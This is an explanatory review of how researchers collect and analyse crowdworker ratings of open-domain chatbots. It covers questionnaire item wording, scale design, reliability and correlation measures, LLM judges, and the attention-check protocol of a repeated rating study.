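# Crowdsourced human ratings of open-domain chatbots: questionnaire design, reliability and normalisation across corpora

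## What crowdworkers rate and what the scores are used for

An open-domain chatbot is a program for free conversation, in which the user may bring up any topic and there is no fixed task to complete, such as booking a flight. To evaluate one, researchers often pay crowdworkers to chat with it and then fill in a short questionnaire. Crowdworkers are people who do small paid tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. The questions cover separate qualities of the conversation, called dimensions, such as fluency, empathy or relatedness (whether the replies follow from what the user wrote). Developers use the averaged answers to choose between versions of a bot, and researchers use them to argue that a new method is better than an old one. The answers are also the standard for judging automatic metrics, which are computed scores meant to predict people's ratings.

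Researchers ask people to rate open-domain chatbots because free conversation has no single correct reply. A flight-booking program can be scored on whether it books the right flight, but a casual remark has many good replies. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one speaker suggests going to see a film. The reference reply, written by a person, declines and proposes something active instead. A model's reply accepts and mentions that a film about Turing is out. Both replies are fine, but the model's reply scores 0 on BLEU, a metric from machine translation that counts the words and word sequences a text shares with a reference. More references would help a little, but *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) considers it infeasible to collect enough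 to cover the acceptable replies.

### From one conversation to a system-level score

In an invented example, three workers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, rate two bots, A and B. Ana reads the instructions on the platform, accepts the task and chats with Bot A without knowing which bot it is. After she has sent ten messages, a questionnaire asks her to rate three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): the bot's English was fluent, the bot stayed on topic, and the bot kept repeating itself. She answers 7, 6 and 3. The last statement is negative, so the researchers reverse her answer by subtracting it from 8, which gives 5. Ana's score for this conversation is the mean of 7, 6 and 5, which is 6. She then talks to Bot B, and Ben and Chloe also talk to both bots.

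| Worker | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 |
| Chloe | 5 | 5 |
| Mean (system-level score) | 5 | 4 |

The bottom row shows each bot's system-level score, which is the average of all its ratings. Bot A scores one point higher than Bot B, but this result depends on Ben, a harsh rater, rating both bots. If Ben had rated only Bot A and the other two raters only Bot B, Bot B would have scored higher, 5 to 4. Researchers can correct for this with methods such as z-scores.

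The standard deviation describes how far scores spread around their mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Bot A's scores differ from their mean of 5 by 1, −1 and 0, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.8. Bot B's is about 1.4 because Ben gave it a 2. (Many programs divide by one less than the number of scores, which gives 1.0 and 1.7.) The mean becomes steadier as workers are added. Its uncertainty is measured by the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent ratings. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 0.15 for a hundred ratings and almost 0.9 for three.

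Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, used a similar method with real workers, seven statements and a scale from 0 to 100. They expect a lot of random error in any single rating and rely on large samples to cancel it out. That works only for random error. If most workers prefer long replies, averaging more ratings will not remove that bias.

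### Live chats, ready-made texts and bots talking to themselves

Ana took part in the conversation she scored, so this is an interactive evaluation. In a static evaluation, the rater reads a reply or a transcript without having taken part. According to the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), the difference is that in an interactive task, what the model writes in one turn affects what it has to respond to in the next.

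Static tests, in which raters score single replies to fixed contexts, can miss faults that only show up over several turns. *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues, 2019) describes a bot that answers "you're weird" with an apology. That is sensible as a single reply, but in a live chat the bot kept apologising whatever the user wrote. Static results also depend on who picked the contexts, so *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Google's paper on the chatbot Meena, added 100 live chats per bot, each 14 to 28 turns long, to its static test.

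A practical advantage of static evaluation is that a team can reuse old conversations and compare a new bot with them directly. Bot-to-bot chat, also called self-chat or self-play, is cheaper still. A bot talks to a copy of itself or to another bot, and people or a metric score the result. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) advise some scepticism about this method in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* because no human steers the conversation, but they grant that it has proved useful in experiments.

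Raters can also score different amounts of text. At the turn level, they judge each reply. Meena's workers marked every reply as sensible or not and as specific or not, and the bot's score was a percentage of replies. At the conversation level, they judge the whole chat once, as Ana did, so they can consider repetition and contradiction. A system-level score is the average of all the bot's ratings.

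A measure can compare systems well even if it rates single dialogues poorly. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, checks an automatic judge against human ratings of 360 dialogues. The judge agreed with people only moderately on the coherence of single dialogues (a weighted kappa of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it put pairs of systems in the same order as people did 84.3% of the time, presumably because errors on single dialogues partly average out.

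The last choice is between single scores and pairwise comparison. Ana's 6 is a single score. In a pairwise comparison, she would say which of two replies or conversations was better. The 46 students in *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) did both. They scored each chat from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions, and after every second chat they picked the better of the two on each dimension. With comparisons, raters don't have to decide what a 4 means, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly, reaching 45 for ten bots.

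### Reliability, validity and correlation

A measurement is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when repeated, and valid to the extent that it captures the quality it is named after. If new workers rate the two invented bots a week later and the scores come out at 5.1 and 3.9, the questionnaire looks reliable. But if workers agree with its empathy item whenever the replies are long, that item's scores will repeat every week while measuring length instead of empathy. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) links poor reliability to random error, which evens out over repeated measurements, and poor validity to systematic error, which persists.

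Checking validity is harder. Nobody can observe an abstract quality directly, so there are no true scores to compare with (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025, *Position*). This problem affects even the label "open-domain". In *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, Doğruöz and Skantze (2022) had two annotators classify 50 of the Meena test chats, in which workers were free to talk about anything. Both annotators labelled 44 of them small talk. The figure was 49 for 50 chats between two humans under mostly the same instructions, so the set-up produced the narrowness more than the bot did. In *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots*, Skantze and Doğruöz (2023) later used the term "open-domain paradox" for the way an instruction to chat about anything makes the talk narrower.

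In a follow-up pilot, one tester had 16 kinds of conversation, such as complaining or making plans, with both Facebook's chatbot Blender and another person. Five judges compared each pair of chats, and the median judge preferred the human in 15 of the 16. In an earlier crowd evaluation, Blender had won 49% of comparisons with humans. The harder conversations can't explain the whole gap, because the human won at small talk too, so something else in the pilot must also have differed.

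Researchers usually express both reliability and agreement with people as a correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). If people score four bots 2, 3, 4 and 5, and an automatic metric scores the same bots 10, 20, 30 and 80, the means are 3.5 and 35. Multiplying each bot's differences from the two means and adding the products gives 37.5 + 7.5 − 2.5 + 67.5 = 110. The squared differences sum to 5 for the people's scores and 2,900 for the metric's. Dividing 110 by √(5 × 2,900), which is about 120.4, gives a correlation of 0.91. It is below 1 because the metric's jump from 30 to 80 departs from a straight line.

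Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks. Both lists put the four bots in the same order, so the Spearman correlation is 1. If the metric swapped the two middle bots, the correlation would drop to 0.8.

Neither coefficient depends on the level of the scores, so adding 20 points to every score from the metric leaves both unchanged. Both can also mislead when the list of bots is very short, since with two bots and no ties the only possible values are 1 and −1.

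A test-retest check scores the same outputs twice and correlates the two sets of scores. Scores can be highly repeatable, and so reliable in the sense used here, but still have poor validity. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small language models score 300 answers to questions (not chats) three times each. One model gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine people's scores and were 23 points too high on a 100-point scale.

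Low reliability limits how strongly two measures can correlate. According to Xiao and colleagues, the correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If crowd ratings have a reliability of 0.64 and a metric has 0.81, the maximum is 0.72, so a low correlation may be partly due to unreliable ratings. Unreliable ratings do not explain BLEU's low correlations in the study by Liu and colleagues, where two random halves of the human judges had a Spearman correlation of about 0.95 with each other. The version of BLEU that counts single words and word pairs had a correlation with human ratings of 0.36 on Twitter conversations and 0.04 on technical support chats.

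### Three meanings of "corpus"

Papers on chatbot ratings use "corpus" to mean three easily confused things. The first is the training corpus, the text a bot learned from. Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained some of their bots on film dialogue and others on 109,000 conversations from a casual forum on Reddit. The second is the source of the conversations that people rate, which may be contexts drawn from an existing collection, live chats, or self-chats. The third is the rating campaign, which has its own workers, scale and instructions and produces a published rating dataset.

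In their static test, Ghandeharioun and colleagues sampled contexts from the two training corpora, so film-trained bots answered film lines and Reddit-trained bots answered Reddit posts. A gap between the two groups' scores could therefore come from the bots or from the contexts. In the live chats, users supplied the conversation, and the same questionnaire was used for every bot.

Mehri and colleagues note that most large rating campaigns define a new scheme, and that "fluency", "readability" and "grammaticality" can be three names for the same thing. A mean of 4 is the midpoint of a 1–7 scale but close to the top of a 1–5 scale. Even when the scale is the same, Smith and colleagues say that teams often have to rate old bots again alongside a new one because the pool of workers changes over time. Higher scores in one corpus may therefore reflect better bots, easier contexts or more lenient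 workers.

### Why people still rate chatbots in 2026

The obvious replacement for a crowdworker is an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score the conversation. It is faster and cheaper, and sometimes works very well. In *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026), LLM ratings of dialogues with a persona correlated very highly with human ratings.

Results are much worse in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026), which had four models judge 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers who had rated the conversations themselves. The best judge reached a Spearman correlation of 0.32 with the speakers' ratings. The judges could tell the great conversations from the terrible ones, but on ordinary pairs they were right less than 70% of the time, while always picking the longer conversation was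 right 61.3% of the time. On 200 phone-style calls about flights, most of them with AI agents, people agreed on which agent did the task better in 84.2% of comparisons. Most of the judges did no better than always picking the shorter call, which scored 65.0%.

These models were fairly small and the conversations were spoken, so the result may not carry over to stronger judges of written chat. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) tested a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, and reports correlations with human annotations of 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style. The test had only 50 samples, so the true correlation behind a measured 0.35 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6.

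Better models may well close these gaps, but showing that they have requires human ratings for comparison, collected again for each new kind of conversation. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a common compromise, in which automatic judges run continuously and people audit samples. Other studies collect human judgements directly because they measure people's impressions. In *HAL* (2026), Prolific workers chatted with two bots side by side and chose the more human-like one. Participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026) rated a chatbot's empathy on 101-point sliders after each conversation.

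People also disagree with each other, and a single judge's score doesn't show this. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 Prolific participants compare 28 models in pairs, with each message going to both models at once. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older. All three authors work at Prolific, which supplies the raters and so has an interest in the conclusion, but they have released the data for others to check.

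## Surveys of practice: which qualities are asked about and how items are worded

Two surveys counted the qualities that chatbot papers ask raters about. In *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, Liang and Li (2021) reviewed 105 papers from six language-technology conferences between 2016 and 2020 and found more than 27 names for qualities. The most common was overall quality, in 40 papers, followed by fluency (34), relevance (29) and informativeness (26). In *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, Finch and Choi (2020) reviewed 20 papers and listed 21 names, 11 of which occurred in only one paper. Raters chatted with the bot in only two of the 20 papers. Most of the others used static evaluation, so much of the existing wording suits single replies better than whole conversations.

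### One name, several meanings

Papers often use the same name for different questions. Under "fluency", Liang and Li found papers that asked about correct grammar, about phrasing compared with a native speaker's, and about how likely it was that a human had written the reply. By their reading, nearly half of the papers that reported fluency had measured grammaticality or naturalness instead. A bot that writes natural but ungrammatical replies, such as "gonna be late, sorry!!", could lose to a bot that writes stiff, complete sentences on one paper's fluency item and beat it on another's. Liang and Li make a similar complaint about coherence, which in half of the cases meant relevance, consistency or keeping to the context. Some papers gave no definitions.

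Papers also often use different names for the same quality. Finch and Choi compared definitions and concluded that six names (relevance, appropriateness, coherence, context coherence, logic and sensibleness) all meant roughly whether a reply fits what came before it. They also found a paper that defined "consistency" as whether the reply was fluent and grammatical, though elsewhere it usually means that the bot doesn't contradict itself.

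Automatically matching criteria by name doesn't work well because similar names can refer to different qualities. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, collected the criteria from 3,334 papers on text generation, about a quarter of them on dialogue. Merging similar names would have combined factual correctness with factual consistency, for example, so they had a language model sort the criteria into 117 kinds of quality. Two people checked a sample of 155 and gave the sorting average marks of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5.

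*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a form on which researchers record what they mean by each criterion. They fill in the type of quality, the aspect of the output that raters judge, and whether raters judge the output on its own or against something else, such as the input. For example, raters can judge grammar from the reply alone, but they also need the user's message to judge relevance. With this information, readers can compare two "fluency" scores without guessing from the name what each one measures.

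Both surveys also propose a standard list of qualities. Liang and Li recommend readability, relevance, consistency, informativeness and naturalness. Finch and Choi recommend eight qualities, including relevance, consistency and informativeness from Liang and Li's list. The other five are grammaticality, emotional understanding, engagingness, proactivity (whether the bot moves the conversation on to new topics) and overall quality.

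The lists differ partly because Liang and Li had static evaluation in mind. They leave out engagingness because a rater can't judge it from one reply, but that reason doesn't apply when the rater has just had a whole conversation. They prefer readability to grammaticality because software can check grammar, and they reject overall quality as too vague, although it was the most common item in their own count. Both lists are based on the authors' reading of definitions. Correlation studies can test whether raters also treat the merged qualities as one.

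### Four questionnaires side by side

The table below shows four questionnaires that people filled in after a conversation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used five seven-point items on their platform, neural.chat, where people had to chat for at least three turns before rating. In *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019), crowdworkers chatted for six turns with one of 28 versions of a bot. Ji and colleagues used seven statements, each rated with a slider. The newest questionnaire comes from DSTC12, a competition for automatic metrics described in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its raters were undergraduates, who chatted for about 15 turns on topics such as finding an apartment.

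Quotation marks show published wording, and the other entries are names of items or short descriptions.

| Quality | Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 7 steps | See and colleagues, mostly 4 steps | Ji and colleagues, 0–100 slider | DSTC12 (Mendonça and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | "How FLUENT was the chat bot?", with a note about grammar | "How naturally did this user speak English?" | "The chatbot's English was fluent and natural throughout the conversation" | – |
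| Fit with the conversation | Relatedness | "How much did the user seem to pay attention to what you said?" | "The chatbot stays on topic" | "Responses address the given context or query well" |
| Repetition | Diversity | "How repetitive was this user?" (3 steps) | "I felt that the chatbot kept being repetitive during the conversation" | "How repetitive was this chatbot?" |
| Sense and consistency | – | "How often did this user say something which did NOT make sense?" | "The chatbot was consistent throughout the conversation" | – |
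| Interest | – | "How interesting or boring did you find this conversation?" | "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting" | – |
| Enjoyment | – | "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" | "The conversation with the chatbot was fun/enjoyable" | – |
| Human-likeness | – | "Do you think this user is a bot or a human?" | "It was obvious that I was talking to a chatbot" (rather than a person) | – |
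| Curiosity | – | "How much did the user try to get to know you?" | – | The same question, about "the chatbot" |
| Empathy | Empathy | – | – | "Do you think your conversational partner had genuine empathy?" |
| Proactivity | – | – | – | "Responses actively and appropriately move the conversation along different topics" |
| Trust and competence | – | – | – | Four items: the partner seems trustworthy, skilled, talented, capable |
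| Overall | Quality | – | Mean of the seven items | "How was the conversation?" |

See and colleagues also had workers guess which of two characters the bot was playing. That item has a right answer, so it tests how well the bot conveyed its character, whereas the other items record workers' opinions.

The DSTC12 list seems to be assembled from earlier ones. Its curiosity question copies See and colleagues' almost word for word, and its proactivity entry is Finch and Choi's definition. Reusing wording makes studies easier to compare, but this list mixes four questions, four statements and two definitions. Raters can't answer "How repetitive was this chatbot?" with "agree", so the items can't all share one set of answer options.

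Skill, talent and capability are also hard to tell apart. The organisers' instructions for an automatic judge describe both skill and talent in terms of accurate and relevant information. The instructions also define proactivity as anticipating the user's needs, whereas the table describes it as moving between topics. If people and an automatic judge disagree on proactivity, it may be because they rated different things.

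### Questions or statements

See and colleagues wrote questions, each with its own set of answer choices. For repetition, the choices run from "Repeated themselves over and over" to "Always said something new". Ji and colleagues wrote statements, which workers rate on a slider from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every statement uses the same scale, so workers have to learn it only once.

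Agree/disagree statements have two drawbacks. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Disagreement can also be ambiguous. A worker who disagrees that it was obvious they were talking to a chatbot may have thought they were talking to a person, or may have spotted the chatbot only after a while. The question used by See and colleagues avoids this by offering four answers, from "Definitely a bot" to "Definitely a human".

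A question can still lead workers to rate something other than the bot. When See and colleagues made their bot use rarer, more specific words, workers enjoyed talking to it more, but the scores for interest did not clearly improve. They suspected that workers had rated the task, in which two strangers get to know each other, rather than the bot. The question about interest was indeed about "this conversation", while most of the others were about "this user".

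In a follow-up, workers read two conversations and picked the more interesting speaker, and were told to ignore the other side of each conversation. They preferred the more specific bots in 56% to 84% of comparisons. The follow-up changed the format as well as the wording, so it can't prove that the wording was at fault, but naming the bot in the item is an easy precaution.

The way a chatbot's messages are displayed can affect ratings as much as the wording of the question. See and colleagues corrected the capitalisation and spacing of their bot's messages before showing them to raters, because they found that the raw lower-case text interfered with fluency ratings.

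### Labels and the number of steps

Ji and colleagues label only the two ends of their slider. They argue that labels such as "poor", "medium" and "excellent" make raters less consistent, and cite Alexandrov's 2010 summary of the problems with such adjectives. One problem is that a label meant to be neutral can carry its own meaning.

That argument is weaker against See and colleagues' labels for repetition, which describe what the bot did. Two workers are more likely to agree on whether the bot "sometimes said the same thing twice" than on what counts as "okay". A slider without labels also has a drawback, since each worker has to decide what a 70 means. Ji and colleagues adjust for this afterwards using each worker's mean and spread.

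Teams also use rating scales with different numbers of points. Finch and Choi found nine papers that rated fluency, using four scales among them (0–2, 0–3, 1–5 and 1–10).

A rough calculation shows how much precision a coarse scale loses. Suppose that raters' opinions of a bot have a standard deviation of a quarter of the scale's length (1.5 points on a 1–7 scale) and that each rater rounds to the nearest step. If the scale's length is set to 1, the variance of their opinions is 0.25², or 0.0625, and rounding to steps of width w adds about w²/12. Four steps leave three gaps, so w is 1/3 and rounding adds about 0.009, which a team would need about 15% more raters to offset. With seven steps, w is 1/6 and the team would need only about 4% more.

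Going from seven steps to a 0–100 slider therefore gains little precision, as long as the ratings spread over several steps. Ji and colleagues chose the slider mainly because it lets them adjust for harsh and lenient workers, run standard significance tests and detect careless workers. Adjusting for harsh and lenient workers doesn't require a slider, since Ghandeharioun and colleagues also adjusted for each rater's habits with seven steps. Experiments that compare formats directly are a better guide than this calculation, which doesn't account for how people use a slider.

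Fewer steps can also be easier to explain. See and colleagues used three steps for rating repetition because they found this made the instructions clearer. An odd number of steps leaves a middle answer, and *Towards a Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Empathetic Conversational Systems* (2024) recommends five steps with "Neutral" in the middle. But "Neutral" can mean either that the bot was average or that the rater had no opinion.

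### Negative items

Two of Ji and colleagues' seven statements, about being robotic and repetitive, describe faults, so the researchers reverse those answers. Including such items partly offsets acquiescence. If a worker puts every slider at 80 without thinking, the five positive items score 80 and the two negative ones score 20 after reversal, for a mean of 63. With equal numbers of positive and negative items, the mean would be 50, the middle of the scale.

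Negatively worded items can cause confusion. Ji and colleagues point out that a positive statement and its negative counterpart are not always true opposites, since a bot that isn't boring need not be interesting. Raters can also misread a negative. See and colleagues ask how often the other speaker said something that did NOT make sense, and the lowest answer is "Never made any sense". A hurried worker who means "never" as praise could choose that answer and give a good bot the worst score.

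Researchers can also get the direction of a scale wrong. DSTC12 pairs the dimension "Non-Repetition" with the question "How repetitive was this chatbot?", so a high score could be good or bad. The organisers suspect that some participants reversed certain dimensions because the definitions were inconsistent. A team that uses negative items should state which end of the scale is good and check a few conversations by hand.

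### Order, overall scores and repeated questions

See and colleagues ask about enjoyment first and whether the other speaker was a bot or a human near the end. This order may help because a worker who has just decided that the speaker is a bot might judge its English more harshly. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, outside raters scored whole conversations on Finch and Choi's eight dimensions, with the dimensions in random order. One answer can still influence the next, but random ordering spreads that effect across the items.

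An overall score can come from a separate question or from averaging the other items. Ji and colleagues average their seven items, weighting each equally. Because "interesting" and "fun" are both about enjoyment, enjoyment makes up two sevenths of the score, while staying on topic makes up one seventh. With a separate overall question, each rater decides how to weight the qualities. Liang and Li find such a question vague for this reason, but researchers can use it to check which qualities correlate with a high overall rating.

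These questionnaires measure most qualities with one item each. Psychologists often use several items for one quality and average the answers, which is a Likert scale in the strict sense. If each of k items has reliability r and their errors are independent, the mean has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), according to the Spearman–Brown formula. For example, the mean of three items that each have a reliability of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.75.

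The DSTC12 items on skill, talent and capability could form a three-item scale for competence. But a student who answers three near-synonyms within a minute probably makes a similar error each time, so averaging them is likely to help less than it would if the errors were independent. Three items for each of eight qualities would also mean 24 questions after every chat. A team with a fixed budget may do better to pay for more conversations, which would also average out differences between chats.

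### Rewriting a bad item

*Towards a Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Empathetic Conversational Systems* quotes a fluency item from earlier work on empathetic chatbots: "Could you understand the responses? Did the language seem accurate?" Workers answer both questions with a single rating. If a bot's messages are clear but full of grammatical mistakes, one worker may give it a 5 for clarity, another a 2 for grammar and a third something in between. If the average later drops from 4 to 3, the developer can't tell from the score whether to work on clarity or grammar.

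The table shows one way to repair the item. The last three versions are invented.

| Version | Answers | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Could you understand the responses? Did the language seem accurate?" | 1–5 | Two ideas share one answer |
| Could you understand the chatbot's messages? | 1–5 | It is a yes-or-no question, so the steps have no clear meaning |
| How easy was it to understand the chatbot's messages? | Very hard, hard, easy, very easy | Workers may draw the line between "easy" and "very easy" in different places |
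| How many of the chatbot's messages were hard to understand? | None, one, two or three, four or more | Longer chats give the bot more chances to fail |

Fixing the length of the chats solves the last problem. The researchers can then score "none" as the best answer without asking workers to think in negatives. They can add a separate item for grammar if they need one.

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* extends this approach. Instead of rating consistency from 1 to 5, raters mark whether each message from the bot contradicts something the bot said earlier and, separately, whether it contradicts the user. Raters agreed more on most of the labels than on most of the 1–5 items, though marking each message takes more work than answering one question at the end.

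A team should try the new item on a few dozen people before the main study. With a current chatbot, nearly all of them may answer "none", and the item would then hardly help to choose between bots, even though its wording is fine.

### Which items still separate good bots

Scores that bunch at the top of a scale leave little room to show that one bot is better than another, which is known as a ceiling effect. Finch and Choi ran into this with their own chatbot from the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition for universities. One of the authors rated 100 of its conversations from 1 to 5 on all eight dimensions. The table gives the average scores for conversations with an overall rating of 1 and for those with a 4. (Only three conversations got a 5.)

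| Dimension | Overall rating of 1 | Overall rating of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 5.00 | 4.71 |
| Consistency | 4.94 | 4.82 |
| Relevance | 1.94 | 3.89 |
| Proactivity | 1.64 | 2.93 |
| Emotional understanding | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Ratings for grammaticality and consistency were near the top of the scale even in the worst conversations, because people had written the bot's replies by hand. Ratings for emotional understanding stayed at the bottom because the team hadn't tried to build it in. These items might separate other bots well, so a ceiling or floor depends on the bots as much as on the question.

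The strong rise in relevance may partly reflect one person's general impression, since the same author gave both scores. With the overall ratings users gave during the competition, average relevance rose only from 2.20 to 3.40.

Large language models have more generally pushed fluency scores to the top of the scale. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024), in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, had three members of their lab read 100 short dialogues by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. None of the three found a fluency problem, so the scores had no spread and the correlation between annotators could not be calculated. The annotators did find some faults in coherence and common sense, and Mendonça and colleagues recommend evaluating these qualities instead of fluency and relevance.

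Their fluency item was a yes-or-no question about correct writing and grammar. Bots that never make a grammatical mistake may still differ in naturalness, so the result supports dropping the grammar question more strongly than it supports dropping every question about language.

Yang and colleagues found that more recent human evaluations of dialogue, up to 2025, used fluency and informativeness much less than earlier ones did, probably because models had improved. Their finding is about which qualities researchers chose to measure, so it doesn't show how the bots scored. The DSTC12 list, which students used with versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models, has no fluency item.

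*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also leaves out grammar. Participants used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with statements that the chatbot was knowledgeable, balanced, repetitive, helpful and easy to understand, among others. People who talked about health gave lower scores for knowledge, helpfulness and enjoyment than those who talked about finance or policy. Scores on these items therefore still varied in 2026, but this difference between topics does not show whether the items would distinguish two strong chatbots on the same topic.

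An item with high average ratings can still distinguish between bots, because ratings vary less near the top of the scale. If 90% of raters give Bot A a 7 and the rest a 6, while 95% give Bot B a 7 and the rest a 6, the means are 6.90 and 6.95. Each bot needs about 220 independent ratings before this gap of 0.05 is twice its standard error, a common rule of thumb for a real difference. With a gap of one point and a standard deviation of 1.5, 18 ratings per bot are enough. If every rater gives both bots a 7, the item can't distinguish between them, however many ratings are collected.

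Another option is to let workers say that a bot does too much of something. See and colleagues' question about curiosity has four answers, from not asking about the worker at all to asking "too much", and the third is the best. This could suit fluent bots that more often err by doing too much. But workers may be reluctant to choose "too much". Only 11.9% did so for a version of the bot that asked a question in 99.5% of its messages.

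The mean is also misleading for such an item. If half of the workers choose 2 and half choose 4, the mean is 3, the best answer, although no worker chose it. Reporting the share of workers who chose the best answer avoids this problem.

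## A full collection protocol and what happened when it was repeated

In 2018, the organisers of ConvAI2, a competition for small-talk chatbots, discarded one of their two sets of human ratings. Volunteers had chatted with the bots through Facebook Messenger and Telegram and scored each conversation out of 5. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, explain that many of these chats were senseless, offensive or did not follow the instructions, and that the organisers had no systematic way to identify them. One volunteer who typed little more than "Bye" over and over gave the bot a 5, while another who had a sensible chat about dogs gave it a 4.

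The organisers kept the other set of ratings, from paid Mechanical Turk workers, and used it to choose the winner. Workers rated how much they enjoyed a chat of four to six turns on a scale from 1 to 4, and each bot received 100 ratings. The winner, Lost in Conversation, scored 3.11, and the runner-up, from Hugging Face, scored 2.68. Two people then scored a random sample of both bots' chats without knowing which bot was which, and both also preferred the winner. The failure was therefore limited to the unpaid volunteers' ratings, although later papers sometimes cite ConvAI2 as if it had discarded all its live ratings.

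Another weakness of ConvAI2 was that it used automatic metrics to choose which of the 23 entries people would rate, so the best bot may have been eliminated before anyone talked to it. One of these metrics, F1, was based on how many words a reply shared with a reference reply. The organisers found that a bot that always answered "i am you to do and your is like" would have beaten every entry on F1.

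### Six chats per worker

Ji and colleagues wanted live ratings from paid workers that would come out the same if collected again. They took five models from ParlAI, Facebook's open-source toolkit for dialogue research, and ran each with and without a persona (about five sentences of invented facts, such as a job or a hobby). This gave ten bots, which they tested without any automatic pre-selection.

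A worker on Mechanical Turk first reads instructions to hold six conversations, each with a different chatbot. Before each one, the worker types in a topic and notes whether they like it, dislike it or feel ambivalent about it. The topic stays on the screen, and the worker presses a button to record any change of subject. A counter shows how many messages the worker has sent, and they cannot move on until it reaches ten. Then the worker rates the seven statements on sliders and starts the next chat.

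The instructions also include an example of a useless conversation, in which the user answers "wow" to everything. Workers are asked to talk to the bot as if it were a person they wanted to talk to. Among the workers whose ratings Ji and colleagues kept in the first run, 84% liked the topic they chose and 9% disliked it.

Five of the six bots are ordinary bots from the set of ten. The sixth is deliberately bad, and the worker doesn't know that it exists or where it comes in the order.

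### The deliberately bad bot

The bad bot replies without using what the user wrote. For each reply, it picks a random line from the training dialogues and replaces a run of words with a run of the same length from another dialogue. It replaces more words in longer lines: one in the shortest lines, three in lines of six to eight words, and five in lines of 16 to 29. In most lines the first and last words stay in place. In an invented example, the eight-word line "I love to walk my dog on Sundays" might become "I love to four new tyres on Sundays". The bot is easy to build and runs without supervision.

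Ji and colleagues then check each worker separately. A worker who does the task once gives 35 ratings to the ordinary bots (five chats with seven statements each) and 7 to the bad bot. They compare the two sets of ratings with a significance test, which gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the worker did not distinguish between the ordinary bots and the bad one. If p is 0.05 or more, they drop all of the worker's ratings.

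Suppose Ana rates the ordinary bots around 55 and the bad bot around 20. Her p-value will be far below 0.05, so she is kept. Dan sets every slider to 80 to finish quickly. His ratings for the two groups are the same, so he is excluded.

Dan would have passed a more common check, the gold-standard item, in which researchers mix in a conversation whose quality they already know and exclude workers who score it wrongly. If that conversation is a good one, anyone who scores everything high will pass, and Ji and colleagues write that in their experience many workers try this. Gold-standard conversations also can't be used in an interactive evaluation, because they have to exist in advance and so the worker can't have taken part in them.

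The same gap can occur at the other end of the scale. For *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), 20 people on Prolific read transcripts and judged whether the user in each was a human or a bot. The researchers included one conversation with an obviously bot-like user and excluded anyone who did not mark that user as a bot. Together, this rule and one excluding people who left work unfinished removed four of the 20. Someone who marked every user as a bot would have stayed in. Adding a transcript with an obviously human user would close the gap, because no single answer would be right for both.

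The significance test can also let inattentive workers through. It works well against workers who move each slider at random, since only about one in twenty of them will show a significant difference by luck. But the seven ratings of one chat are not independent. A worker who pays no attention might make up an overall impression of each chat and answer all seven statements to match. A rank-based test (the kind Ji and colleagues use to compare bots) will then find a significant difference if the bad bot happens to get the lowest or second-lowest of the six impressions, which happens one time in three. Giving each worker two bad bots would make such luck rarer, but would require another chat.

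### The results of the repeat

Ji and colleagues ran the whole procedure twice with free choice of topic. They ran it a third time with a topic from the bot's persona, which the worker saw as an opening statement. (The bots without a persona knew nothing about it.)

| | First run | Second run | Run with set topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 249 | 248 | 248 |
| Workers who passed | 69.5% | 56.0% | 69.0% |
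| Conversations | 1,525 | 1,480 | 1,450 |
| Conversations kept | 1,075 | 838 | 1,030 |
| Correlation with the first run, overall scores | – | 0.969 | 0.984 |

The correlations compare the ten bots' system-level scores, adjusted for each worker's average and spread. The pass rate fell by 13 points between the first two runs, more than chance would easily produce with about 250 workers in each. The second group of workers was evidently different, or worked differently, but the bots still ranked in nearly the same order.

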